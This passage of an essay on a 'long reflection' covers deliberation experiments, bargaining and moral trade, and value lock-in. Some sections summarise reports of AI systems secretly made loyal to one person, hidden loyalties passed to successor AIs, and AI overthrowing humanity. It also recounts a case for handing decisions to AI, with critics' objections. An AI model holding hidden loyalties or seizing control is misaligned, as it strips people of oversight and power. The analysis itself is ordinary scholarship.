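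The discussion groups also differed greatly. At the end of the lesson, students could pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours. In one group, 1 of 19 students took the pledge, and in another, 11 of 14 did. One teaching assistant recalled that after a student stood up and announced that they would pledge, others seemed readier to join in. More students also pledged if their teaching assistant had told them about being vegetarian. All the groups had read the same article, so the argument alone can't explain such different results. If a classroom's reaction to an argument depends this much on who speaks first, the same may be true of larger groups.

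### Why some groups move apart and others together

Discussion can make people more extreme. In a 2005 experiment reported in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs. People talked in small groups with others from their own city about a global warming treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative, even in anonymous answers. Members of each group also agreed more with one another than before, so deliberation would have seemed successful to someone who saw only the Boulder groups.

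Sunstein calls this tendency group polarisation and gives two main reasons for it. People adjust their position to fit in with the rest of the group, and they hear mostly arguments for the side they already favour. To illustrate the second reason, suppose six liberals each know three arguments for the treaty and one against, and no two know the same argument. Once they have shared all their arguments, each knows 18 for and 6 against, so the difference has grown from 2 to 12. If they judge by counting arguments, they will be far more confident than before, even though nobody has been dishonest or careless.

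If three of the liberals were replaced with conservatives who each know three arguments against the treaty and one for it, the group would have 12 arguments on each side, so everyone should end up in the middle. If people only count arguments, this would happen whether or not the treaty was a good idea, because their conclusion would depend on who was in the group.

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, designed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think under better conditions. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known American example, "America in One Room". In September 2019, 526 registered voters from around the country spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Another 844 people who did not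 take part answered the same survey questions as the participants at about the same times.

The organisers randomly divided the voters into groups of about 13, so most people met opponents as well as allies. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing papers, which gave the best arguments for and against each proposal. Moderators made sure the groups covered both sides, without giving their own opinions. Each group also agreed on questions to put to panels of experts who disagreed with one another. The organisers were looking for convergence rather than consensus, in the terms used earlier, so nobody had to vote in public or reach a joint decision, and the voters gave their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire.

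Before the weekend, Republicans and Democrats were strongly divided on 26 of the 47 proposals that participants discussed. The parties' average positions moved significantly closer on 20 of these. The share of Republicans who wanted the United States to admit fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. The share who supported letting people stay if their parents had brought them into the country illegally as children rose from 36 to 61 per cent. The people who did not attend hardly changed their minds.

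Even many people who had started at one end of the scale moved. Republicans whose support for admitting fewer refugees had been 10 out of 10 averaged 6.5 afterwards. Democrats who had started at 0 averaged only 0.7. Some change is expected, because people who start at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. On a few proposals, such as a Green New Deal with large public investments in renewable energy, the parties came no closer.

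On four of the five most divisive immigration proposals, Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction rather than towards each other, and the parties came closer because Republicans moved further. On economic questions, participants as a whole moved to the right. If participants had only counted arguments, and each side had the same number, their views would not have shifted in this pattern, so the content of the arguments probably mattered. Some of the movement might instead have come from a slant in the briefing papers or the choice of experts, although more than 90 per cent of participants strongly denied that their moderator had tried to influence them.

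The Dallas and Colorado experiments differed in so many ways that we can't tell from them alone which difference mattered most. Both the mixed groups and the briefing papers gave people new arguments from the other side. Confidential answers reduced the pressure to conform in Dallas, but people in Colorado also answered anonymously and still became more extreme, so privacy alone is probably not enough. Information alone does not seem to be enough either. Fishkin and colleagues point to earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. They think deliberation helps mainly by giving people a reason to be accurate, because someone who expects to explain her view to an opponent will examine it more carefully than someone who only wants to defend it.

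A Finnish experiment on immigration, published in 2015 by Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä, helps to separate these explanations. They put some people in like-minded groups but gave them moderators, rules for respectful discussion and background information. Groups that opposed immigration did not become more hostile to it and, if anything, became more accepting. Good rules can therefore prevent some of the polarisation that Sunstein describes, even in like-minded groups. This is useful for a long reflection because people will often prefer to reflect with others like themselves.

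### After everyone goes home

The new opinions from Dallas did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, questioned the participants again ten months later, in the middle of a bitter presidential campaign. They had combined each person's answers to the 26 divisive questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative):

| Average score of participants | Before | Just after | Ten months later |
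|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |
| All five areas | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 |

On immigration, about 70 per cent of the change had disappeared. A comparison with the people who had stayed at home no longer showed a clear effect of the weekend on participants' overall score. The warmer feelings participants had developed toward the other party also faded.

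The weekend may have had a more lasting effect on how people took part in politics, which Fishkin and colleagues call a civic awakening. Ten months later, participants followed the campaign more closely than the comparison group and were more likely to think their opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. This difference had not appeared just after the weekend, so they had presumably kept learning on their own.

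Fishkin and colleagues also report how people planned to vote a year after the weekend. Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 points among participants and by 4 points in the comparison group. Part of this gap reflects the fact that participants were already more liberal and better educated than the comparison group before they arrived in Dallas. The researchers tried to allow for such differences by predicting each participant's vote from their original characteristics and opinions. Most participants voted much as predicted, but those slightly left of centre were more likely to choose Biden than predicted.

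People may have reached better conclusions over the weekend, then returned to their old opinions because they went back to one-sided news and like-minded friends. In a long reflection they would not have to go back, so the effects might build up over time. Alternatively, they may have gone along with an unusual setting for three days and afterwards recovered the values they really held. We can't tell from the opinions alone which explanation is right. Either way, the agreement in Dallas depended on the setting, and someone would have to maintain such a setting for centuries and decide what counts as a balanced briefing.

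### An AI mediator

In-person deliberation for everyone on Earth would be extremely expensive, so some researchers have tried using AI to run deliberations. The best-known attempt is the "Habermas Machine", which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, presented in the journal *Science* in 2024. Each participant in a small group writes an opinion on a public policy question. A language model drafts several statements that might express what the participants have in common. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts, and the system selects the one with the best overall ranking. The participants then criticise that statement, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new one.

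In experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and found the machine's statements clearer and less biased. Participants' opinions often moved closer together during deliberation, and the revised statements gave real weight to the minority's criticisms. The results were similar in an online assembly designed to be representative of the British population.

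The Habermas Machine leaves out much of what Habermas had in mind. Participants never speak to one another. Each writes to the machine, which searches for a statement the group will approve. A skilled human mediator does something similar, and it can be very useful when people have to live together. But because the system selects statements for being acceptable, a statement that includes a prejudice the whole group shares may win wide approval. A statement can also win support by leaving out whatever people disagree about most.

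In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (2025), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch described different kinds of deliberation to about 1,850 people in Germany. People who read about a deliberation run by AI were less willing to take part and expected it to be worse than people who read about one run by humans. Participants were giving first impressions of a description, so opinions may change as people get used to AI. But if only enthusiasts join AI-run deliberations, even a fair process will leave out many people's values.

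### Choosing the question, and knowing the answer

The researchers chose topics on which they expected opinions to change. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer chose meat partly because they thought students' opinions about it were unstable. In Dallas, Fishkin and colleagues expected the largest changes on the most partisan questions, because people had probably heard only one side. But a critical-level theorist who has spent twenty years on population ethics has already heard the totalist's best arguments. Their disagreement is much more like the disputes that a long reflection would have to settle, and a weekend of balanced briefings would probably do little to resolve it.

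The stakes were also low. A student who accepts the argument against meat can order a bean burrito instead of a chicken one, and answers to the Dallas questionnaire were not binding. People might think harder if their answers decided how a galaxy is used, but they would also have more reason to bargain, mislead others and protect their own interests.

Most of these experiments measure whether people change their minds or come to agree, but cannot show whether their new opinions are better. The lesson on meat comes closest to showing this, because most philosophers who write about the subject think that people in rich countries should eat less factory-farmed meat, so students who moved in that direction moved towards the theorists' view. But the students had read an article by one of those theorists, and in the first experiment vegetarians led all the groups. A lesson with an equally skilful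 article in favour of factory farming might have moved them the other way.

Researchers could test for convergence by giving many separate groups the same question but different first readings, teachers and starting opinions, then letting them find and criticise each other's arguments for several years. If nearly all the groups reached the same view, that would be much better evidence of convergence than one group's agreement. It would show that the order of events had not decided the result, but not whether the groups had found the right answer or shared a mistake.

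## How unequal power and bargaining shape the result

Unlike the voters in Dallas, people deciding what to do with the galaxies will have a lot to gain by holding out for a better offer, and some will have money, weapons or machines that others lack. They might all willingly accept a consensus whose terms depend on how well each party could have done alone and how much it could have harmed the others. Such a consensus would be poor evidence of who had the better arguments.

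### Dividing one unit of resources

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard model of bargaining in 1950. Two parties can share something if they agree, and each gets some fallback if they don't. Nash's rule picks the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. He proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It wastes nothing, treats parties in identical positions identically, doesn't depend on the scale used to measure each party's satisfaction, and gives the same answer if you remove options the parties weren't going to choose.

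Suppose two groups with different moral views must divide one unit of resources, and each values a share in proportion to the share's size. The first group gets *x* and the second gets 1 − *x*.

- If neither gets anything without a deal, the rule maximises *x*(1 − *x*), and each takes 0.5.
- If they would get 0.6 and 0.1 without a deal, because fighting would waste the other 0.3, the rule maximises (*x* − 0.6)(0.9 − *x*). The first group takes 0.75 and the second 0.25.

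In the second case, each group gains 0.15 over its fallback, so both may think the deal is fair, even though one ends up with three times as much as the other. The merits of their moral views don't affect the result. A group gets a larger share here because it can manage well without a deal, not because others listen to it, as they did to the bloc in DeGroot's model.

The date of the bargain matters too, because fallbacks change. Suppose the groups are equally strong today and would each get 0.3 without a deal, so they would agree on half each. If one group expects its fallback to rise to 0.6 and its rival's to fall to 0.1, it has a reason to prolong the reflection for a few years, while its rival has a reason to sign at once.

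MacAskill and Moorhouse point out in their Forethought essay on convergence that people's wants also change as they grow richer. Suppose that ordinary people and a group of enthusiasts must divide ten units. The first unit is worth 100 points to the ordinary people, because it pays for a good life, and each further unit is worth 1. Every unit is worth 1 point to the enthusiasts. If neither side would have anything without a deal, Nash's rule gives the ordinary people one unit and the enthusiasts nine. The ordinary people then have 100 of a possible 109 points, and the enthusiasts have 9 of a possible 10. But if the ordinary people had secured a good life before the talks began, each further unit would be worth 1 point to either side, and they would split the ten units evenly. Enthusiasts therefore do best by bargaining while everyone else is still poor, and the resulting split is efficient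 but not obviously fair.

### Moral trade

Bargaining can also leave everyone with more of what they value. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about animals. Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty, and eats meat because it is a bit more convenient. They agree that he will become a vegetarian and she will give 1 per cent of her income to the poor. Each thinks the trade makes the world better, although neither has changed the other's mind.

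*Moral trade* is Ord's term for an exchange that depends on a difference in moral views. It can work even between opponents. For example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. Their gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The deal can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's, each sees the original plan as a net gain of $500 for their own cause. They will still prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar there does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their campaign.

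Trust is the main practical obstacle. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping to his diet and that he would not have become a vegetarian anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect very capable AI to find good trades that people would otherwise miss and to make contracts enforceable. Enforceable contracts would help Victoria trust that Paul is keeping to his diet, but no contract can establish what he would have done otherwise. People may also behave badly so that others will offer them something to stop. Someone who thinks animals don't matter could start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will make him an offer. Ord replies that if such offers made things worse overall, people would stop making them.

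Moral trade produces agreement without making the parties' values converge. Ord notes that Rawls called an agreement that each side keeps for its own purposes a *modus vivendi*, and contrasted it with an overlapping consensus, in which people cooperate for the right reasons. Rawls worried that a modus vivendi lasts only as long as the balance of power stays the same. A settlement meant to last for millions of years would have to survive many changes in that balance or include a way to prevent them.

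### What a minority could buy

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that if few futures are near the best, trade is the most likely way to reach one. It would require only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, to reach the right moral view, want to act on it, and bargain with everyone else. They compare this minority to a collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth but can buy most of the coins because their owners would rather have the money.

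Bargaining works best when one side is easy to satisfy. Suppose that most people want the common-sense utopia, and a few are totalists who want as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the totalists every other galaxy within reach. Both would get nearly everything they want, even if the totalists began with little power, because the majority cares so little about distant galaxies. A minority could similarly bargain for better treatment of digital minds if the majority didn't care much either way.

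Trade also works when the same resources can satisfy two groups at once. People who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom might create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. Other differences also help. Some groups may prefer nearby stars, want their share sooner, or be more willing to bet on a galaxy that aliens may already have settled.

But trade achieves little when both sides want everything for different purposes. Suppose two groups each own one galaxy and value additional galaxies without limit. Each would get a value of 1 from using its own galaxy alone. Even if they found a use for both galaxies that was almost perfect by both standards, each would get just under 2, and usually no such use exists. Groups with similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine two people who both value worship above all but worship different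 gods, so that each would find it easier to trade with an environmentalist than with the other.

The share of resources that people with the right view start with therefore matters a great deal. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess, very roughly, that if one person in 1,000 is an altruist of the relevant kind, about one in 100 of the people who want unlimited resources will be too. Once people with limited wants had sold their claims to distant galaxies, the altruists might own something like 1 per cent of those galaxies. That is ten times their share of the population, but it would yield far less than half the possible value. Their share would be smaller if great wealth led many more people to want galaxies for themselves.

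Ord gives a more general reason for optimism. Moral trade makes the world better by the participants' own standards. People's moral views are probably somewhere near the moral truth, if there is one, so trade should usually bring the world closer to what is right. This argument depends on the moral truth not being alien to most people, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that.

### Threats

A party can also improve its position by making its rival's fallback worse. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Suppose they would otherwise split one unit evenly, but Alice commits to mistreating many animals if the talks fail. She loses nothing by doing this, and for Bob it is as bad as losing 0.4 units. Nash's rule now maximises *x*(1.4 − *x*), where *x* is Alice's share, so she gets 0.7 and Bob gets 0.3. If they agree to this split, no animals are mistreated,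 but Bob loses two fifths of his share, which he may think Alice will waste. If he refuses and she keeps her word, the result is worse for him than if they had never met.

People who hold the correct moral view may be unwilling to make threats of this kind, and could lose most of their resources to people who aren't. If anyone carries out a threat, the harm could outweigh a great deal of successful trade, because on many views bad things count for more than good ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse summarise the prospects for a mostly-great future through trade roughly as follows:

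| What the correct moral view is like | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and goods can easily make up for bads | Likely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, but bads weigh heavily | Unlikely | Much more likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and goods and bads count separately | Unlikely | Much more likely |
| Value has no upper limit | Unlikely, unless the view can share resources with its rivals | Much the same |

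MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they have not studied threats closely. Researchers publish little about the subject because discussing it might make threats more common. A law against threats might be a remedy, but those who expect to profit from making them would have to accept it, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are not sure that it would be stable.

### Goods that everyone wants a little

People who each want everything used for a different purpose may still share a weaker wish. MacAskill, Tom Davidson and Mia Taylor explore this possibility in Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026). A moral public good is something that many people want for moral reasons, whether or not it benefits them, such as an end to poverty in distant countries.

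Suppose a million people each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with happy copies of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everybody values. Each person thinks a galaxy of their own copies is a thousand times as good as a galaxy of civilisations. Acting alone, they all make copies, and each gets a value of 1. If they all agree to create civilisations instead, each gets a million galaxies at a thousandth of the value, or 1,000 in total, so even very selfish people would gain from the deal.

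The gains depend on how many people take part. In another example, $100 trillion belongs either to one ruler or to ten billion people in equal shares. A person gets √*x* from spending *x* dollars on personal comforts, 0.025 for each dollar spent on copies, and 0.000000000005 for each dollar that anyone spends on civilisations. The totals come out as follows:

| Who decides | Comforts | Copies | Civilisations |
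|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | Nothing |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | Nothing | $99 trillion |

When people agree to contribute together, each dollar one person gives brings $10 billion in total. That total is worth 0.05 to that person, twice as much as a dollar spent on copies. With fewer than five billion people, the agreement would not be worth making. This is an argument for spreading power widely, and it doesn't require anyone to become less selfish.

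But each person would do better still by keeping their own money while everyone else paid. A contract that takes effect only if everyone signs would fail if one person refused. If it needed only 90 per cent to sign, many would hope to be among the 10 per cent who didn't pay. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, so that nobody could expect them to pay for it. MacAskill, Davidson and Taylor conclude that a government with the power to tax is the best solution at present.

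Their result also depends on people's preferences. Today people seem to give a roughly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does, and if that continues, cooperation won't increase the share. If personal wants are easily satisfied, a dictator may even spend more on shared goods than billions of people who can't cooperate, because he has only one set of personal wants to satisfy first. People may also prefer to cooperate with a smaller group. A nationalist who values his country's benefit a hundred times as much as the world's would rather join a billion compatriots than all ten billion people. Finally, cooperation produces more of what people agree on, whether or not an idealised theorist would approve, and that could include punishing wrongdoers too harshly.

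### Who takes part

When only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the right moral view. Suppose one person in 1,000 holds that view. If ten people picked at random ruled the world, the chance that at least one held it would be about 1 per cent. If 10,000 did, at least one would almost certainly hold it. Real rulers are not a random sample, and people who fight their way to power may be less likely than most to care about the good. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* adds that a variety of moral views among the powerful plausibly improves reflection as well as making trade possible.

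AI could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar observe that even dictators now depend on soldiers, officials and workers. In the bargaining model, this dependence gives ordinary people bargaining power, since a ruler whose army and workforce refuse to cooperate has a very poor fallback. If AI systems could do all of these jobs and obeyed only the ruler, the ruler would still have nearly everything after talks failed, while everyone else would have nearly nothing.

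Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist that military robots put his orders first. The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to him and have them build the same loyalty into their successors. Or a few people might keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or design weapons. The report recommends, among other things, that developers check their systems for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy military AI from several suppliers. Power could also become concentrated without a coup, because automation may move income from workers to the owners of capital, who are far fewer. (If technology made such power permanent, later reflection would hardly matter.)

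Even with wide participation, a constitution that let the majority ban things outright, with no room for deals, could rule out the futures that a minority values most. Suppose that 90 people mildly dislike the idea of strange digital civilisations and would each lose 1 point if they existed, while ten people would each gain 50 points. A majority vote would ban these civilisations by 90 to 10. If the groups could trade, the ten could give every opponent something else worth 2 points and still be far ahead. Politicians do trade votes, and Ord gives the example of a senator who holds the balance of power and supports several government bills in return for the one policy she cares about most.

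Animals, people who don't yet exist and digital minds that nobody has built can't bargain. Nash's rule multiplies the gains of the bargaining parties, so anyone else's interests count only as far as one of those parties cares about them. Advocates for chickens would have to give up some of their own share to get the chickens better treatment, whereas if the chickens were a party, the others would have to offer them something. Trustees could speak for the absent parties, but the people present would still choose the trustees.

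### Handing the decisions to AI

If people bargain selfishly and ignore those who can't speak, perhaps someone better should decide. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humanity should eventually let AI systems make most of the important decisions. The author is a pseudonymous utilitarian blogger who wrote the essay as a guest post while visiting Forethought. These systems would reflect on moral arguments and revise their values. If they found moral truths, they would follow them. Otherwise they would look for a compromise, as if in a parliament where each view had seats in proportion to the share of people who would hold it after ideal reflection. If half of humanity would become totalists and a fifth would accept a critical-level theory, those theories would get 50 and 20 per cent of the seats.

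Bentham's Bulldog doesn't think present AIs are ready for a hand-off. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming against them, are better at philosophy than the best humans, have stable preferences, and are willing to keep revising their values. The AIs should also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company. To prevent one AI company from controlling the process, governments could require AIs from several developers to agree on a plan.

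Such a hand-off would seem to disenfranchise humanity. Bentham's Bulldog answers that the usual alternative would exclude far more beings, because nearly all future minds will probably be digital. One way to hand over power would be to give digital minds political rights, and they might become so numerous that they made nearly every decision. Humans could keep control of the solar system and a large share of resources, which is most of what they care about. Bentham's Bulldog also suspects that a say in government is valuable mainly because it leads to good decisions. On that view, a human veto over wiser AIs would be like letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen at chess. People already elect representatives to decide for them, and few object that children can't vote.

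Several readers were not persuaded. One objected that companies and states can rewrite the AIs they control, so if AIs could vote, their owners could create as many loyal voters as they liked. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled this way would not be the virtuous ones the proposal requires. The reader answered that virtue doesn't protect an AI from someone who has the means to change it. This objection is serious because Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect. An agreement between several AIs would also offer less protection if a few people had tampered with all of them.

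Other readers asked how anyone could tell that an AI reasons well about morality. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers. They could judge whether an argument was careful, but they disagree about most of the conclusions. The comparison with chess fails because nobody can have a record of wins in ethics. Another reader doubted that anyone knows enough about the values of ten billion people to work out a fair compromise, and said that strangers constantly misjudge his reasons for voting for Brexit.

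A more sympathetic reader distinguished control over one's own life from control over society's largest decisions. Most people have almost no control over those decisions now, and under a benevolent AI they might be freer in their daily lives than they are today. Another participant added that one person's vote hardly affects the government in a very large democracy.

### Whether a good outcome is enough

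Many political philosophers would reject the hand-off even if they were sure that the AIs would decide well. They think power over other people needs a justification that those people can share, and that being right is not enough. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund asks would-be expert rulers: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Thomas Christiano argues that because people have different interests and are biased towards their own, only an equal say treats them publicly as equals. A wise ruler who excludes them gives them no reason to believe that their interests count as much as anyone else's.

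Estlund and Christiano can say that a legitimate decision was a mistake but was still the people's to make. Their view therefore differs from the proceduralist claim that a fair process determines which values are correct. On their view, an idealised theorist who disapproved of humanity's consensus would be entitled to argue against it but not to overrule it. The same principle counts against some unanimous agreements, because a group that accepted 0.3 instead of 0.5 under threat has consented only in a very weak sense.

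From this point of view, Bentham's Bulldog's comparisons are weak. Voters can dismiss their representatives, and children grow up and get the vote, whereas most humans would never catch up with a superintelligence. The proposal suggests that an early hand-off should include a legal way for humans to take power back, but that right would be of little use if the other side controls everything needed to enforce it.

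Giving every participant an equal say doesn't protect those who can't take part. If humanity chose by a perfectly democratic process to spread factory farming to other planets, the animals would be no better off than if a dictator had made the same choice. And if some digital minds turn out to be persons, the principle that everyone affected deserves an equal say would give them most of the votes. Defenders of the principle would then have to explain what an equal say means when one side can make a billion copies of its supporters before a vote.

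## Decisions that become permanent before reflection ends

A long reflection would have to keep humanity's largest choices open for centuries or more. Any sufficiently powerful group might make those choices in the meantime, and an equal say in the reflection would then be worth little to everyone else.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance in each century that people make a permanent decision before they finish reflecting. The chance that the choices are still open after 10,000 years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, people would have to cut the risk to about one in 950 per century. If reflection took only one century, a risk of one in ten would give the same 90 per cent chance.

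### What counts as lock-in

In *The Precipice*, Ord uses "lock-in" to describe key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman find this hard to apply because it depends on who is supposed to be able to make the change. A ruler may be free to repeal a law but never want to, and he may have designed his subjects so that they don't want him to either.

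They define lock-in by what an extremely well-informed observer could predict. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was really uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes have any serious chance afterwards. Extinction is one example. Another is *global value lock-in*, after which everyone with power holds values from a much narrower range than before, and those values are very unlikely to move outside that range.

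Under this definition, a successful long reflection would also end in lock-in, because people who had worked out what to aim for would be unlikely to change their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition doesn't distinguish such a society from one whose ruler imposes his first guess. The danger for a long reflection is lock-in that happens before the reflection is finished.

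### How values could become permanent

Regimes and moral codes have changed because rulers died, children disagreed with their parents, soldiers disobeyed, inventions upset the economy and foreign armies invaded. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task about as well as a person, could remove most of these causes of change. He expects AGI to speed up research so much that the relevant technologies arrive within years or decades of one another.

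AI could enforce a constitution forever. A government that dominated the world could train an AGI to understand its constitution and want to enforce it, give that AGI control of robot soldiers and police, and store copies of it in many places. Later AIs' goals might change as they learned, so the government could restart a stored copy of the original to check them. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant.

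The copies are easy to keep intact. If three copies of a number each have an independent 1 per cent chance of damage, the majority will be wrong at most 0.03 per cent of the time. With nine copies, the chance is about one in 80 million. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less certain that the AI's goals would stay the same while it learned, but they think an institution could probably prevent drift. For instance, it could have several restarted copies each learn about a hard case in a different way and then debate it. A very cautious institution could forbid any philosophy that might change its values.

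Institutions that keep reflecting might all come to similar values, perhaps because moral realism is true. In that case, only institutions that refused to reflect could preserve whatever values they started with. Anyone who wants their present values to last would then have a reason to stop reflecting on them.

They claim that this is feasible, not that anyone will do it. They are most confident that it is feasible for a civilisation that stagnates on Earth for millions of years. They also think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, unless it met aliens.

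Very long lives would remove another cause of change. MacAskill imagines that Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. The copies would matter more than his long life, since they would leave him with no rivals. *AGI and Lock-in* cites an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, presumably because rivals remove so many of them first.

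Even rulers who die could design their successors. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their makers will be able to choose what they want. A dictator could design a population to adore him, and then he wouldn't need to spy on it. Free societies could have a similar problem. The physicist Max Planck thought that science often advances because older scientists die and younger ones grow up with better ideas, and moral progress may work the same way. If parents and companies made sure that every new mind shared the morals of the day, they would remove a source of progress, even if they meant well.

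People might also fix their own values. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would change his mind, and a party member could do the same with her party's doctrine to prove her loyalty. Ordinary people might feel pressure to make themselves permanently unable to consider views that their community finds abhorrent. Some changes would also remove the desire to reverse them. For example, someone who chose to obey a certain teacher, and to keep wanting to obey him, would not want to undo either choice.

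Rivals could still interfere from outside. A single state or alliance could end this by dominating the world, and whose values last would then depend on who held power at the start. But a balance of power could be just as permanent if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks star systems may be this easy to defend. If so, whoever settled them first, or was rich enough to buy them at auction, could keep them indefinitely. Owners might trade some later, but the final distribution would still depend heavily on the first one.

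A government could make its power permanent in stages. MacAskill describes one that can secure itself for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure the next 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the government has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period. It then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years. If it learns enough to halve the risk with each new period, to 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on, its chance of lasting for ever is about 81 per cent.

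### Whether early choices would wash out

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI taking control from humanity. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. Suppose the future will be worth either 1 or 0, and both are equally likely today. If by 2100 an informed observer would give the better future either a 79 or a 21 per cent chance, depending on what had happened, the variance would have fallen by about a third, from 0.25 to 0.17. MacAskill doesn't derive his estimate from anything. Even if he is right, about two thirds of the variance would remain at the end of the century, so much about the future's value would still be undecided.

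Many longtermists doubt that anything people do now, short of causing extinction, can have predictable effects in a million years. They expect later events to erase those effects, as they have erased the effects of most things people did in the distant past. In reply, MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where nobody can predict the ball's path while the wheel spins but the ball always comes to rest in one slot. He thinks history has been turbulent because people lacked the means to control what came after them, and that they may soon have those means.

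He also thinks extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. He gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if nobody on Earth did. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect *who* lives here. AI systems that overthrew humanity would also probably build their own civilisation, so anyone who thinks this would be bad in the long run already believes that an event this century can have a lasting effect on how good civilisation is.

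Some readers of the argument replied that people who can rewrite themselves will become less predictable. They thought self-modification would work like faster evolution, and that people who fixed their values would lose to those who could still adapt. People also get bored, and colonies many light-years apart would struggle to stay alike.

I think this reply is right about the early stages, when easier self-modification would let people try out values that nobody holds today. But some of those values would include a wish never to change again, and people who adopted them would stop changing while everyone else continued. In a competitive economy, somebody could probably displace them, but not if each group owned a star system that nobody could conquer. So the reply works against self-modification on its own but is much weaker against self-modification combined with easy defence.

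### Enforcing the wait

Postponing irreversible choices is itself a large decision. In Stocker's example, reducing the danger of nuclear war to almost nothing might take a world government or one state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and people were supposed to reflect before deciding whether to create either. MacAskill has suggested that the participants might have enhanced their minds, and deciding whether to do that raises the same difficulty. *Long reflection*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes the more general objection that people constantly have to trade safety against keeping moral options open, so it may make no sense to finish one before starting the other.

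The participants might also be poor judges of the actions that made their reflection possible. Aristotle defended slavery in a society that depended on it. Stocker asks what would happen if people could reach the long reflection only by creating and destroying trillions of conscious AIs. The philosophers taking part would have a strong motive to conclude that those AIs didn't matter.

Once the wait had begun, some people would want to end it. Suppose a group values a completed reflection at 10, being the first to settle the galaxy at 6, and seeing a rival do so first at 1. If *q* is the chance that everyone else keeps waiting, then waiting is worth 10*q* + (1 − *q*), which is more than 6 only if *q* is above five ninths. Even a group that prefers to wait will therefore launch if it thinks there is more than about a 44 per cent chance that somebody else will. Stocker concludes that everybody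 would foresee this and that the reflection would have no chance of finishing. This is too strong, because no group in this example has a reason to launch while they all trust one another, though that trust would have to last for about 500 generations.

Breaking the agreement might also take few resources. MacAskill estimates that the Sun gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies beyond it. Nobody could realistically catch such a craft, so whoever enforced the wait would have to prevent every launch.

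Stocker infers that the wait would need authoritarian institutions, and asks whether it would be fair to the people living through it. They would give up new technologies for descendants further from them in time than the builders of the pyramids are. Longer lives would let people see the results of their sacrifice, but the reflection was also meant to decide whether to extend life that much.

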